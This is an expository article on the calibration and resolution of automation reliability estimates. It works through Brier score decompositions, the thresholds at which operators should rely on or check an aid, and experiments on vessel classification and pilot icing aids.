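# Calibration and resolution of automation reliability estimates, and when operators rely on them

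## What calibration and resolution are, and what each is worth to an operator

A decision aid is automation that recommends a judgement or an action to a person, who may accept or reject it. Examples include software that marks a chest X-ray as abnormal and a cockpit display that advises a pilot against a route through a storm. Automation researchers call this person the operator. Many aids also state the probability that each recommendation is right, which AI researchers usually call the system's confidence.

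Calibration and resolution are properties of an aid's stated probabilities, and an aid can have either without the other. An aid is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases it marks 80% turn out right. It is overconfident if its figures are higher than the observed frequencies, and underconfident if they are lower. Resolution is how well the figures separate cases where the aid is nearly always right from cases where it is often wrong. More exactly, it is how far the observed frequencies for the different figures spread from the aid's overall reliability, which is the share of all cases in which it is right.

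Calibration and resolution matter because an operator has to decide when to rely on the aid, meaning when to act on its output. Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows the aid wherever that gives the better expected result, and otherwise checks the output or decides for herself. Trust, the attitude that the aid will help, influences reliance but is distinct from it. A pilot can distrust a warning and still turn the aircraft round.

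The terms vary by field. Meteorologists, who developed much of the theory, call calibration "reliability", a word that engineers use for the share of cases an aid gets right. Some statisticians now prefer "discrimination" to "resolution", as in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023). Automation researchers also use "resolution" to mean how closely an operator's trust follows differences in what the aid can do.

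### Two aids with the same record

Two imaginary aids, A and B, do the same kind of work. Each is right in 320 of 400 cases, an overall reliability of 80%. A shows a reliability estimate of 80% for every case, while B shows 95% for three quarters of its cases and 35% for the rest. The table also includes a version of B that makes the same recommendations but shows inflated estimates.

| Aid | Stated probability | Cases | Right | Observed frequency |
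|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| B | 95% | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| B | 35% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| B, overstated | 99% | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| B, overstated | 75% | 100 | 35 | 35% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A has no resolution because it gives every case the same figure, so an operator who already knew the aid's overall reliability would learn nothing from the display. B has a good deal of resolution. The overstated version of B is badly calibrated but has the same resolution as B, because its two figures still divide the cases into the same two groups.

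An aid might recommend an answer with only a 35% chance of being right because, with a dozen possible answers, that may well be the best one available. The example assumes several possible answers throughout, so that operators cannot work out the correct one just from knowing that a recommendation is doubtful.

Real forecasts can be well calibrated and still have little resolution. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) examined average forecasts of American inflation and growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration. Forecasts for the next quarter were nonetheless much worse than forecasts for the current one. He traced the drop to a lack of resolution, because the forecasters had far less information about which quarters would be unusual. Pohle also points out that several standard forecast tests examine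 only some form of calibration, so they are incomplete when used alone.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual measure of a set of stated probabilities is the Brier score, which dates from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had long complained that scoring schemes tempted them to forecast something other than what they believed. He wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by hedging. In its modern form, for N cases, it is

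Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the figure when there are two.) A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes, a property that statisticians call being strictly proper.

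In Brier's worked example, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, three of them wet, and scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have been calibrated over the ten occasions but had no resolution, and it would have scored worse, at 0.42. Brier saw that agreement between forecast and frequency was not enough to make forecasts useful, and he wrote that the most useful ones in general fall into the extreme classes. He also warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

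Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three terms that keep these considerations apart. The derivation is short. Take all the cases with the same stated probability p, and suppose that the aid is right in a fraction o of them. Their average squared error is o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p², which rearranges to

(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The squared gap between statement and record comes first. What remains, o(1 − o), is the unpredictability left inside the group, which no change of label can remove. Averaging over all the groups, and writing r for overall reliability, gives

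Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = the average of (p − o)²
- resolution = the average of (o − r)²
- uncertainty = r(1 − r)

Each average weights groups by their number of cases. A calibrated aid has zero calibration error, and an aid like A has zero resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the aid is right. For both aids it is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.

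B's resolution is 0.75 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.80)² = 0.0675, so its Brier score is 0.0925, compared with A's 0.16. The overstated B has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.75 × (0.99 − 0.95)² + 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.35)² = 0.0412, which raises its score to 0.1337. Nearly all of that error comes from the quarter of cases where it shows 75% instead of 35%. The next table adds two cases: a version of A that always shows 95%, and an understated B that shows 65% instead of 95% but still shows 35% correctly.

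| Aid and figures shown | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Mean of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| A, overstated: 95% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 | 0.150 | 0.0475 |
| B: 95% and 35% | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0925 | 0 | 0.0925 |
| B, overstated: 99% and 75% | 0.0412 | 0.0675 | 0.1337 | 0.130 | 0.0543 |
| B, understated: 65% and 35% | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 0.1600 | 0.225 | 0.2275 |

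Expected calibration error is the measure that AI papers report most often. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of cases with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. For the overstated B, it is 0.75 × 4 points plus 0.25 × 40 points, or 13 points. For both A and the original B it is zero, so a team that reports only this number has left out whether its aid can separate good recommendations from bad ones.

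Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* offers another way to read Murphy's terms, which is perhaps easier to remember. Suppose each stated probability were replaced with the frequency observed when it was given. Calibration error is how much the replacement would improve the score, and resolution is how much better the replaced figures would then score than a constant display of the overall rate. For the overstated B, replacing 99% with 95% and 75% with 35% lowers the score from 0.1337 to 0.0925, an improvement of 0.0412. The replaced figures beat a constant 80% by 0.0675.

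The relabelling also shows which property is cheaper to obtain. As Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, put it in a short guide, calibration can in principle always be corrected statistically, while no such correction improves resolution. Nothing anyone does to A's label of 80% will make it pick out the cases in which A is wrong. That takes new information or a better model. (The correction itself needs a record to work from, and with few cases at a given level the observed frequency is only a rough estimate.)

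Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, trained a neural network to predict next-day rain from Australian weather records. They then recalibrated it by isotonic regression, which maps raw scores onto observed frequencies without reversing their order. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, fell from 0.089 to 0.008. Accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 79.7%, and the Brier score improved only from 0.153 to 0.142. Most of the original Brier score evidently came from the network's limited ability to predict rain, which recalibration does not improve.

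The Brier score is a poor guide to any one of its three terms because it combines them. An aid that is right 98% of the time and always shows 98% scores 0.0196, far better than B, but has no resolution. A low score doesn't establish good calibration either, though people often read it that way. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions*, simulated a display of the chance that a flight path would come too close to a storm, in three versions with Brier scores of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.17. Students who had the better versions made better decisions. Parmar describes lower scores as better calibration, but different displays could produce the same score. If half of all routes are dangerous, a display that shows 90% or 10%, with both probabilities accurate, scores 0.09. So does a display that shows 100% or 0% and is wrong in 9% of cases of each kind.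 The first is perfectly calibrated, while the second is overconfident but has slightly more resolution. The experiment is good evidence that people benefit from more accurate probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they benefited from better calibration or better resolution.

Parmar's display also differs from A and B in that it gives the probability of an event, danger on the route, rather than the probability that a recommendation is right. Converting between the two is easy, since a 30% chance of rain is a 70% chance that the forecast "no rain" is correct. The Brier score is the same either way, but the values of its three terms can change because the base rate of rain differs from the share of correct forecasts. Researchers therefore need to check what the probabilities refer to before comparing resolution between studies.

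### Why figures near 0 or 1 may mean nothing

People often describe resolution as the closeness of the stated probabilities to 0 or 1. For a calibrated aid this is correct, and the algebra above shows why. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at either end. If the aid is calibrated then p equals o in every group, so the mean of p(1 − p) is the same as the mean of o(1 − o), which is the whole Brier score once calibration error has gone. Hence

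mean of p(1 − p) = uncertainty − resolution

Vieira (2026) explains in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* that this is an application of a general law about variance: the total variability of the outcomes equals the variability between groups plus the average variability within them. In the table, the identity holds for A (0.16 − 0 = 0.16) and for B (0.16 − 0.0675 = 0.0925). A calibrated aid that showed only 100% and 0% would have the maximum resolution of 0.16, and an operator could identify every one of its errors from its figures.

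The identity holds only when the figures match the record. The overstated B has a mean p(1 − p) of 0.0543, well below the calibrated B's 0.0925, but its resolution is the same. Its figures are nearer to 1 on average but also closer together, 24 points apart instead of 60. The version of A that always shows 95% has the lowest mean p(1 − p) in the table, so closeness to 0 or 1 would rank it best of the five aids, even though its figure does not distinguish any case from another.

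In general, closeness to 0 or 1 measures sharpness. The modern usage goes back to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), who held in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. On their definition, sharpness is "a property of the forecasts only" (quoted in Pal, 2009, *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*). Someone can therefore measure it without looking at outcomes, and a designer can produce any amount of it by changing the display. Vieira follows an older convention and uses the same word for the average unpredictability left within groups, which does depend on outcomes. For the overstated B, sharpness is 0.0543 in the modern usage and 0.0925 in Vieira's.

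Gneiting and colleagues' advice therefore depends heavily on the condition "subject to calibration", which real aids seldom meet exactly. Pohle instead asks for high resolution and low calibration error together, which also makes sense for an aid that is imperfectly calibrated. He adds that a forecaster may often face a trade-off between them in practice. The two properties are measured separately, but trying to make finer distinctions may produce figures that fit the record less well.

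### When to follow the aid

If all errors are equally bad, an operator who must choose between the aid's recommendation and her own answer should follow the aid when it is more likely to be right than she is.

Suppose that an operator is right 70% of the time when working alone, and equally good on every kind of case. With A she always sees 80%, always follows, and is right 80% of the time. With B she follows at 95% and decides for herself at 35%. The result is

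0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 70% = 88.75%

The recommendations are right equally often in both scenarios. The extra 8.75 points come entirely from B's figures, which let her step in where B is weak. The gain over following B every time is the share of cases in which she steps in multiplied by her advantage in those cases, or 0.25 × (70 − 35) = 8.75 points.

If she uses the overstated B instead and takes its figures at face value, she follows it every time, because both 99% and 75% are above 70%. That puts her back at 80%. She loses the whole benefit of B's resolution, even though B distinguishes its strong cases from its weak ones as well as before. An operator with long experience of B might learn that 75% means about 35% and recover the benefit, but a new operator has no way of knowing this.

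The Brier score would not have revealed this. The overstated B scores 0.1337, which still looks clearly better than A's 0.16. It also passes a common test of whether a forecast is useful, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states as resolution greater than calibration error (0.0675 against 0.0412). The understated B has exactly the same Brier score as A, 0.16, but an operator who believes its estimates of 65% and 35% rejects every recommendation and is right 70% of the time, the same as she would be without the aid.

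The mismatch arises because the Brier score counts every gap between the aid's stated reliability and its record, while this operator's decision depends only on whether the stated figure is above or below 70%. Showing 99% instead of 95% does not reduce her accuracy, and neither would showing 69% for the cases that should show 35%. Showing 71% for those cases would lower her accuracy by 8.75 percentage points, although the aid's Brier score would be only 0.126, compared with 0.123 when it shows 69%.

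The same miscalibration therefore harms some operators but not others. The table gives the share of correct decisions for operators of different ability. It assumes that each operator is equally good on all cases, knows her own ability, and accepts the displayed figures as accurate.

| Operator alone | With A | With B | With B, overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 83.75% | 80% |
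| 70% | 80% | 88.75% | 80% |
| 85% | 85% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 97% | 97% | 97% | 95.5% |

An operator who is right 30% of the time should always follow either aid, so she gains nothing from resolution. An operator who is right 85% of the time should ignore A, but B still adds 7.5 points, and the overstatement does no harm because 75% is below her own figure. An operator who is right 97% of the time does worse with the overstated B than alone, because she defers to it when it displays 99% but should display 95%. These results assume that the operator is calibrated about her own accuracy. One who is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 96% of the time will reject everything B recommends, even if its figures are calibrated.

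The threshold changes when the possible errors differ in cost. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who may well move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain even though a dry day is more likely. If moving indoors costs C and rain on an outdoor wedding costs L, they should move when the probability of rain times L exceeds C. At 30%, they should move if C is less than 30% of L. A forecast of "no rain" would be of little use to them, and another couple with a cheaper marquee might reasonably stay outdoors at the same probability.

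### When to check

Operators often have a third option, which is to check: to take a second reading, telephone someone, or read the source document. Assume that a check costs a fixed amount and always reveals the right answer. It is then worth making when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a check

where p is the probability that the answer the operator would otherwise act on is right. If an error costs 10 and a check costs 1, she should check whenever p is below 90%.

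A's 80% is below 90%, so she checks every case, at a cost of 1 per case. That is better than following A blindly, which would cost 0.20 × 10 = 2. With B she accepts the recommendations marked 95%, whose errors cost 0.5 per case on average, and checks those marked 35%. (Her own answer, right 70% of the time, would cost 3 per case in errors, so the check is the better choice there too.) The cost per case comes to

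0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

Working with B costs three eighths less than working with A because three quarters of the checks become unnecessary. For many jobs, avoiding unnecessary checks is the main practical use of resolution. A single figure for overall reliability could not do this, because at any given cost of checking it leads to the same decision in every case.

The overstated B also costs 0.625 per case. The operator accepts at 99% and checks at 75%, just as she did at 95% and 35%, because the overstatement moves neither figure across the 90% line. The same overstatement wiped out B's benefit when she chose between following it and deciding alone, but it has no effect here. A modest rise in the cost of a check would make it harmful again. If a check cost 2.8, the line would be at 72%, and she would accept the cases marked 75% without checking them. The cost per case would then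 be 2, compared with 1.075 with accurate figures.

Overstating reliability can also do harm when the estimate has no resolution to lose. If A shows 95% instead of 80%, an operator who could easily check each case stops checking, and her average loss per case doubles from 1 to 2. The same false 95% changed nothing when the only alternative to following A was deciding alone at 70% accuracy.

In practice, checks miss some errors. Multiplying the left side of the rule by the fraction of errors caught accounts for this, and it means the operator should check less often. For example, a check that catches 80% of errors lowers the threshold for checking from 90% to 87.5%.

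### When the operator finds the same cases hard

All these sums rest on a generous assumption, that the operator is equally good on every case. A blurred image is hard for software and also for the person looking at it. Suppose that the operator is still right 70% of the time overall, but is right on 80% of the cases that B marks 95% and on only 40% of those it marks 35%. She should still follow B on the easy cases and decide for herself on the hard ones, since 40% is better than 35%. Her result is now

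0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 40% = 81.25%

B's figures are as well calibrated as before, and its resolution is still 0.0675, but using them instead of following every time now gains her only 1.25 points, down from 8.75. The overstatement therefore matters less, since an operator who believes the 75% and always follows loses only those 1.25 points. If she were right no more than 35% of the time on the hard cases, B's figures would be worth nothing for this decision.

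The opposite pattern would make them worth more. An operator who is right on two thirds of B's strong cases and 80% of its weak ones is also right 70% of the time overall, but with B she would reach 91.25%, because she and the software would make different mistakes. The Brier score and its parts describe only the aid, so they can't be used to tell these operators apart. Working out what an aid's resolution is worth requires measuring how people do without the aid, separately for cases with high and low stated probabilities.

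Two other things can reduce the loss when the operator and the aid are both weak on the same cases. If the operator can check a case at a cost of 1, her weakness on those cases doesn't matter because she checks them, and the cost per case stays at 0.625. And if the task had only two possible answers, a recommendation with a 35% chance of being right would leave the other answer with a 65% chance. An operator who is right 40% of the time on those cases should then choose the answer the aid didn't recommend, and would be right in 87.5% of all cases.

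The rule for following the aid also becomes harder to apply, because it depends on the operator's chance of being right on the current case, and she is likely to know, at best, only her average. Suppose that B was right on 45% of its weak cases and displayed 45% for them. An operator who compared this with her average of 70% would decide for herself. She would be right on only 40% of those cases, so she should have followed the aid.

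## Vessel classification: operators who must estimate reliability from experience

Many aids give a recommendation without a probability. An operator deciding when to follow such an aid has to estimate the probability herself, usually from her memory of the aid's past performance. Calibration and resolution are then properties of her estimate.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See applied the same distinction to trust. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and define its resolution as how precisely it distinguishes levels of capability. They credit this use of "resolution" to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman's 1998 paper, *Trust in Decision Aids*.

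### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See plot the operator's trust against the automation's capability. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Overtrust is the region above it, and may lead people to rely on automation when they shouldn't (misuse). Distrust is the region below it, and may lead them to reject automation that would have helped (disuse). The label "distrust" is slightly awkward, because an operator who is wary of a bad aid is on the diagonal and doesn't count as distrustful.

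Resolution is poor on this diagram when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of all periods and 55% of the time in the other half, and an operator estimates its reliability at 78% in the good periods and 72% in the bad ones. Her estimates differ by only 6 percentage points when the aid's reliability differs by 40, so Lee and See would say her trust has poor resolution.

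Murphy's formula gives a different verdict. Her two figures still divide the cases into the same two groups, so their resolution is the full 0.04, and the squeezing appears as a calibration error of 0.0289. The two vocabularies therefore disagree about which property she lacks. They agree that it hurts her. If she is right 70% of the time alone, she should take over in the bad periods, but 72% is above 70%, so she goes on following the aid. (In practice a gap of 6 points is also easily lost among the ordinary ups and downs of a person's opinion, which would lower resolution in Murphy's sense too.)

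Lee and See add two kinds of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects what particular functions or modes of the automation can do, and low functional specificity when the operator has one opinion of the whole system. It has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the situation. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because the crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. However good the system's long-run record was, the crew could not infer from it whether the system was working on that voyage.

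Real operators are hard to place on the diagram. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for European air traffic management, describe a scale then in use that asked operators to rate their overall trust in the system from 1 to 10. A rating of 7 can't be compared directly with an aid that is right 75% of the time, so it doesn't show whether the operator trusts too much or too little. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller later surveyed trust-calibration experiments and found that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude about the remedies they test. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies have measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, which cannot show whether trust rose and fell at the right moments.

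### Three experiments with ships

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) avoided both difficulties by asking for a probability and by asking after every case. Across three experiments, 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia used a set of rules to assign contacts on a maritime display to one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. For each contact, participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The next screen showed the correct answer and a slider, which they used to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next contact.

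The aid gave no probability estimates, so it had no calibration or resolution for the researchers to vary. They instead changed its overall reliability during the session without warning.

| Experiment | Condition | The aid's reliability, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 contacts) | High | 90% for 40 contacts, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 contacts, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 (160 contacts) | Constant | 75% throughout |
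| 2 | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 contacts each |
| 2 | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 contacts each |
| 3 (160 contacts) | Small drop | 90% for 40 contacts, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 contacts, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 contacts, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 |

Only in the third experiment did participants hear anything about reliability beforehand, namely that the aid had historically been right 90% of the time.

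On average, participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged and never fully reached it. The aid's most recent performance had a large effect on the estimates.

A sensible person would show some of this lag. Someone with a perfect memory and no reason to suspect a change would average everything she had seen. By the end of the first experiment, she would have seen the aid classify 96 of 120 contacts correctly in the high condition and 84 of 120 in the low one. Her final estimates would therefore be 80% and 70%, on either side of the true figure of 75%. Incomplete adjustment alone is thus weak evidence of bias. The pull of recent errors is stronger evidence, because someone who weighed every contact equally would not show it.

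### Learning quickly and learning slowly

A simple model of learning called the delta rule produces both the lag and the pull of recent events. After each contact the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the aid was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, one error takes an estimate of 75% down to 67.5%, while one success takes it up to 77.5%. If the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 75%, the average gap between estimate and truth shrinks from 15 points to about 5 after ten contacts. With α at 0.02 an error costs only 1.5 points, but the gap is still 3 points after eighty contacts. A person who learns at a single rate has to accept either jumpiness or lag.

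Researchers later fitted several models to the judgements of 240 of these participants, and a version of the delta rule with two learning rates fit best overall. This model uses the slowly updated estimate by default and switches to the quickly updated one when the aid's results differ enough from what the person expected. However, the participants varied a good deal, and no single model described them all.

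Lee and See found signs of such differences in earlier research, in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's barely changed. They also report a surprising result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993). People who scored high on a scale meant to measure complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this needs more research.

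Changes in an operator's reliability estimate can easily be mistaken for an ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. With α at 0.1 and an aid that is right on a random 75% of contacts, the estimate typically varies by about 10 percentage points either side of 75%. But the recommendations she rates at 85% are right no more often than those she rates at 65%. By Murphy's formula, this variation adds about 0.01 to her calibration error and nothing to her resolution.

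In the vessel task, participants' estimates may even have swung in the wrong direction. During the 75% phases of the first experiment, the aid was right on exactly six of every eight contacts. If the two errors fell at random within the eight, an error on the first contact raised the chance of success on the second to six in seven, and a success lowered it to five in seven. Participants who lowered their estimates after an error would then have done so just when the aid had become slightly more likely to be right. They could hardly have known this, and the same response might serve them better outside the laboratory. Errors with a common cause, such as fog or a failing sensor, come in runs, so a recent error is a good reason to expect another.

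### Errors that nobody notices

The vessel task also made reliability easier to estimate by showing the correct answer on screen every time. Operators elsewhere may learn of an error late or never, and they are more likely to notice some errors than others. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, evaluated people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability while varying how much experience they had with the aid and how conspicuous its errors were. It assessed the sensitivity and calibration of the estimates separately.

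Sensitivity and average accuracy need to be distinguished because a person can have one without the other. Someone who estimates 40%, 55% and 70% for three aids whose true reliabilities are 60%, 75% and 90% is fully sensitive to the differences between them but 20 points too low each time. Someone who estimates 75% for all three is right on average but has no sensitivity to the differences. A group of participants could therefore get a good average score even if none of them distinguished between the aids.

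Varying both experience and the conspicuousness of the aid's mistakes in the same study is also useful because they should cause different sorts of error. A small sample makes an estimate noisy. After 40 cases with an aid that is right 75% of the time, the observed frequency will typically be off by about 7 points, and after 400 cases by about 2. More experience does not correct the bias from mistakes the operator misses. If she notices only 60% of the aid's mistakes and otherwise keeps perfect count, she will see it fail in 15% of cases instead of 25%, settle on an estimate of 85%, and become more confident in that estimate with further use.

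Older studies suggest which errors people notice, although they measured trust rather than estimated probabilities. Kelly and colleagues describe a study of a medical decision aid by Moffa and Stokes (1997) in which staff began to doubt the system only when its results were far off. Muir had found, using a simulated industrial process, that trust fell as faults grew larger. In a small air traffic simulation by Masalonis and colleagues (1998), controllers trusted an aid less after it failed to warn of a conflict between aircraft than after it gave a false alarm. The researchers attributed this to the more serious consequences of a miss. If so, the controllers' trust reflected how serious errors were as well as how often they occurred. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on the aid, but it makes trust a poor substitute for an estimate of how often the aid is right.

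### Why a correct average doesn't pick out the errors

Even if the operator learns the aid's exact reliability, 75%, that figure is no more useful than aid A's label for deciding which recommendations to check.

The second vessel experiment shows how much an operator could gain by tracking changes in the aid's reliability. In all three conditions the aid was right on 75% of the 160 contacts overall, so an operator who had learned only the average would give the same estimate in each. Suppose she is right 70% of the time when working alone. She would get 120 contacts right in any condition by always following the aid. In the two conditions where reliability alternated between 95% and 55%, she could get 132 right by following the aid in the good phases and deciding for herself in the bad ones. If the session starts with a good phase and she needs ten contacts to notice each later change, her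 total falls to 126.5, and she loses nearly half of the benefit.

Even perfect tracking of this kind only helps an operator distinguish between phases. Within a phase of 40 contacts at 55% reliability, it does not help her tell the 22 good recommendations from the 18 bad ones. The experiments could not have detected an ability to do this, because participants moved the slider before they saw anything about the next vessel that could affect their answer.

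To judge whether the aid is right in a particular case, an operator needs some feature of the case that correlates with the aid's accuracy. Participants in the vessel task had one in every trial, because they had already given their own answer and could compare it with the aid's. Suppose the operator is right 70% of the time and the aid 75%, their errors are independent, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the five wrong classes.

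| | Share of contacts | Aid right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They give the same answer | 54% | 97% | 97% |
| They give different answers | 46% | 49% | 38% |

Without help from a display, she can now split the flat 75% into 97% when she and the aid agree and 49% when they disagree. She should still choose the aid's answer over her own when they disagree, but the split helps her decide which contacts to check. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a check as a loss of 1, then going by the average alone, she should check every contact, for a loss of 1 each. Checking only the disagreements reduces the average loss to 0.61 per contact. These figures are optimistic, because a vessel that is hard for her may also be hard for the aid, and the two will agree when they make the same mistake. She also has to work out her own answer before looking at the aid's, which takes up some of the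 time the aid was meant to save.

Operators can also draw cues from knowing how the aid works. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base trust on: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A performance record gives only an average unless someone breaks it down. An operator who knows the process may recognise that the information the aid depends on is missing for a particular vessel, and one who knows the purpose may recognise that the vessel is of a type the designers did not have in mind.

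Simpson's studies of naval command and control in the 1990s, which Kelly and colleagues summarise, offer some support for this. Simpson gave operators explanations of the system's decision model and how it dealt with uncertainty. The operators neither trusted the system blindly nor questioned every decision, and the explanations helped them predict when it would be right or wrong, which is the kind of resolution that matters for a single case. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to say how well they predicted.

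A cue helps only if it is correlated with the aid's errors. Kelly and colleagues also describe a trial of planning software for air traffic control in which a plan would sometimes have one aircraft climb safely in front of another. The controllers who had to carry out the plans distrusted these ones and watched them closely, expecting the aircraft to come too close to each other. Their trust was highly specific, but if these plans were as safe as the others, it had no resolution in Murphy's sense, and the extra watching may have added to their workload for no benefit. A controller interviewed for another project instead generalized from a single error to every future case, saying that a tool that failed once would never be trustworthy again.

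An operator needs experience to learn whether a cue is useful, and dividing that experience into kinds of case leaves less of it for each kind. Suppose the vessel aid is right on 90% of contacts with a clear signal and 45% of those with a poor one, and a third of all signals are poor. Its overall reliability is still 75%. After 40 contacts, the operator will have seen about 13 with a poor signal, and her estimate of the aid's reliability on them will typically be off by 14 points, twice the error in her overall estimate. The 45-point difference between clear and poor signals is large enough for her to notice fairly soon. A 10-point difference would take her much longer to notice, and she would need to remember two tallies instead of one.

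The alternative is to show operators the evidence. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) proposes "trust cues", visual displays of the risk and uncertainty in the information behind a recommendation, and works through an example in which automation manages missions for several unmanned vehicles. The operator still has to judge what the uncertainty means for the recommendation, but no longer has to infer it from the aid's past mistakes.

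## Aircraft icing and road salting: a probability shown for each case

An operator who learns an aid's reliability from its record mostly learns an average. The aid often has better information than the operator about which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong, and a designer can display that information.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried this with an aid for pilots who run into ice. Pilots find it hard to sense how ice is affecting an aircraft's handling, and a wrong diagnosis can be dangerous. A pilot recovers from a stalled wing, one that has lost its lift, by lowering the nose, but a stalled tailplane generally calls for pulling back and raising the flaps.

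The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence, which changed continually during the flight. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes the display as showing both the current confidence and how it had changed over time.

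Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This last result is slightly odd, because the researchers had told the other group the aid's overall reliability.

McGuirl and Sarter present these results as better trust calibration, but they gave the second group estimates that could have resolution, which a single overall figure can't. The drop in stalls suggests, but doesn't establish, that the aid was right more often when its confidence was high. It is even weaker evidence of calibration, because pilots could have learned to correct for inflated figures. Settling either question requires a count of the aid's right and wrong advice at each level of confidence.

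### How confidence could help a pilot change course

The reversals are the result that resolution explains best. Suppose that an aid is right in 85% of encounters, made up of three quarters where it is right 95% of the time and one quarter where it is right 55% of the time. Suppose also that the correct response visibly improves the handling within a few seconds in 80% of cases, and a wrong response does so in 10%. The pilot follows the advice and nothing improves. The chance that the advice was right is now

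p × 0.2 / (p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 0.9)

where p is the chance that it was right to begin with.

A pilot who knows only the 85% gets 56%, so she should persist with her first response. A pilot who can see the confidence gets 81% if it was 95%, and should also persist. If it was 55%, she gets only 21% and should reverse her response. Both pilots get the same evidence from the aircraft's behaviour, but the one who sees the confidence can judge how much of that evidence she needs before changing her mind.

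Producing such a figure in flight is harder than displaying it. Taylor's own project concerned software that flies a fighter aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot does other work. In virtual reality, pilots saw an estimate of the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, along with a marker showing whether the aircraft's position was offensive, neutral or defensive. They found the marker useful. The win estimate was difficult to compute, and Taylor concluded that it needed to be reliable to be of use. He also found that designers had to slow the displays down, because the software revised its assessments faster than a person could follow. (Slowing them has a price, since a smoothed figure will lag when the aid's confidence suddenly drops.)

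### What wrong advice costs

Sarter and Schroeder had already shown why a pilot would want to tell good icing advice from bad. In their experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed what action to take. The researchers varied whether the information was accurate. No group saw a probability, so the experiment did not vary calibration or resolution.

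Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greater when the display gave commands and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots may catch wrong advice by comparing it with what they already know, which would explain the effect of familiarity.

If right advice brings a gain G over flying unaided, and wrong advice a loss L, the aid is worth having when its chance of being right exceeds

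L / (G + L)

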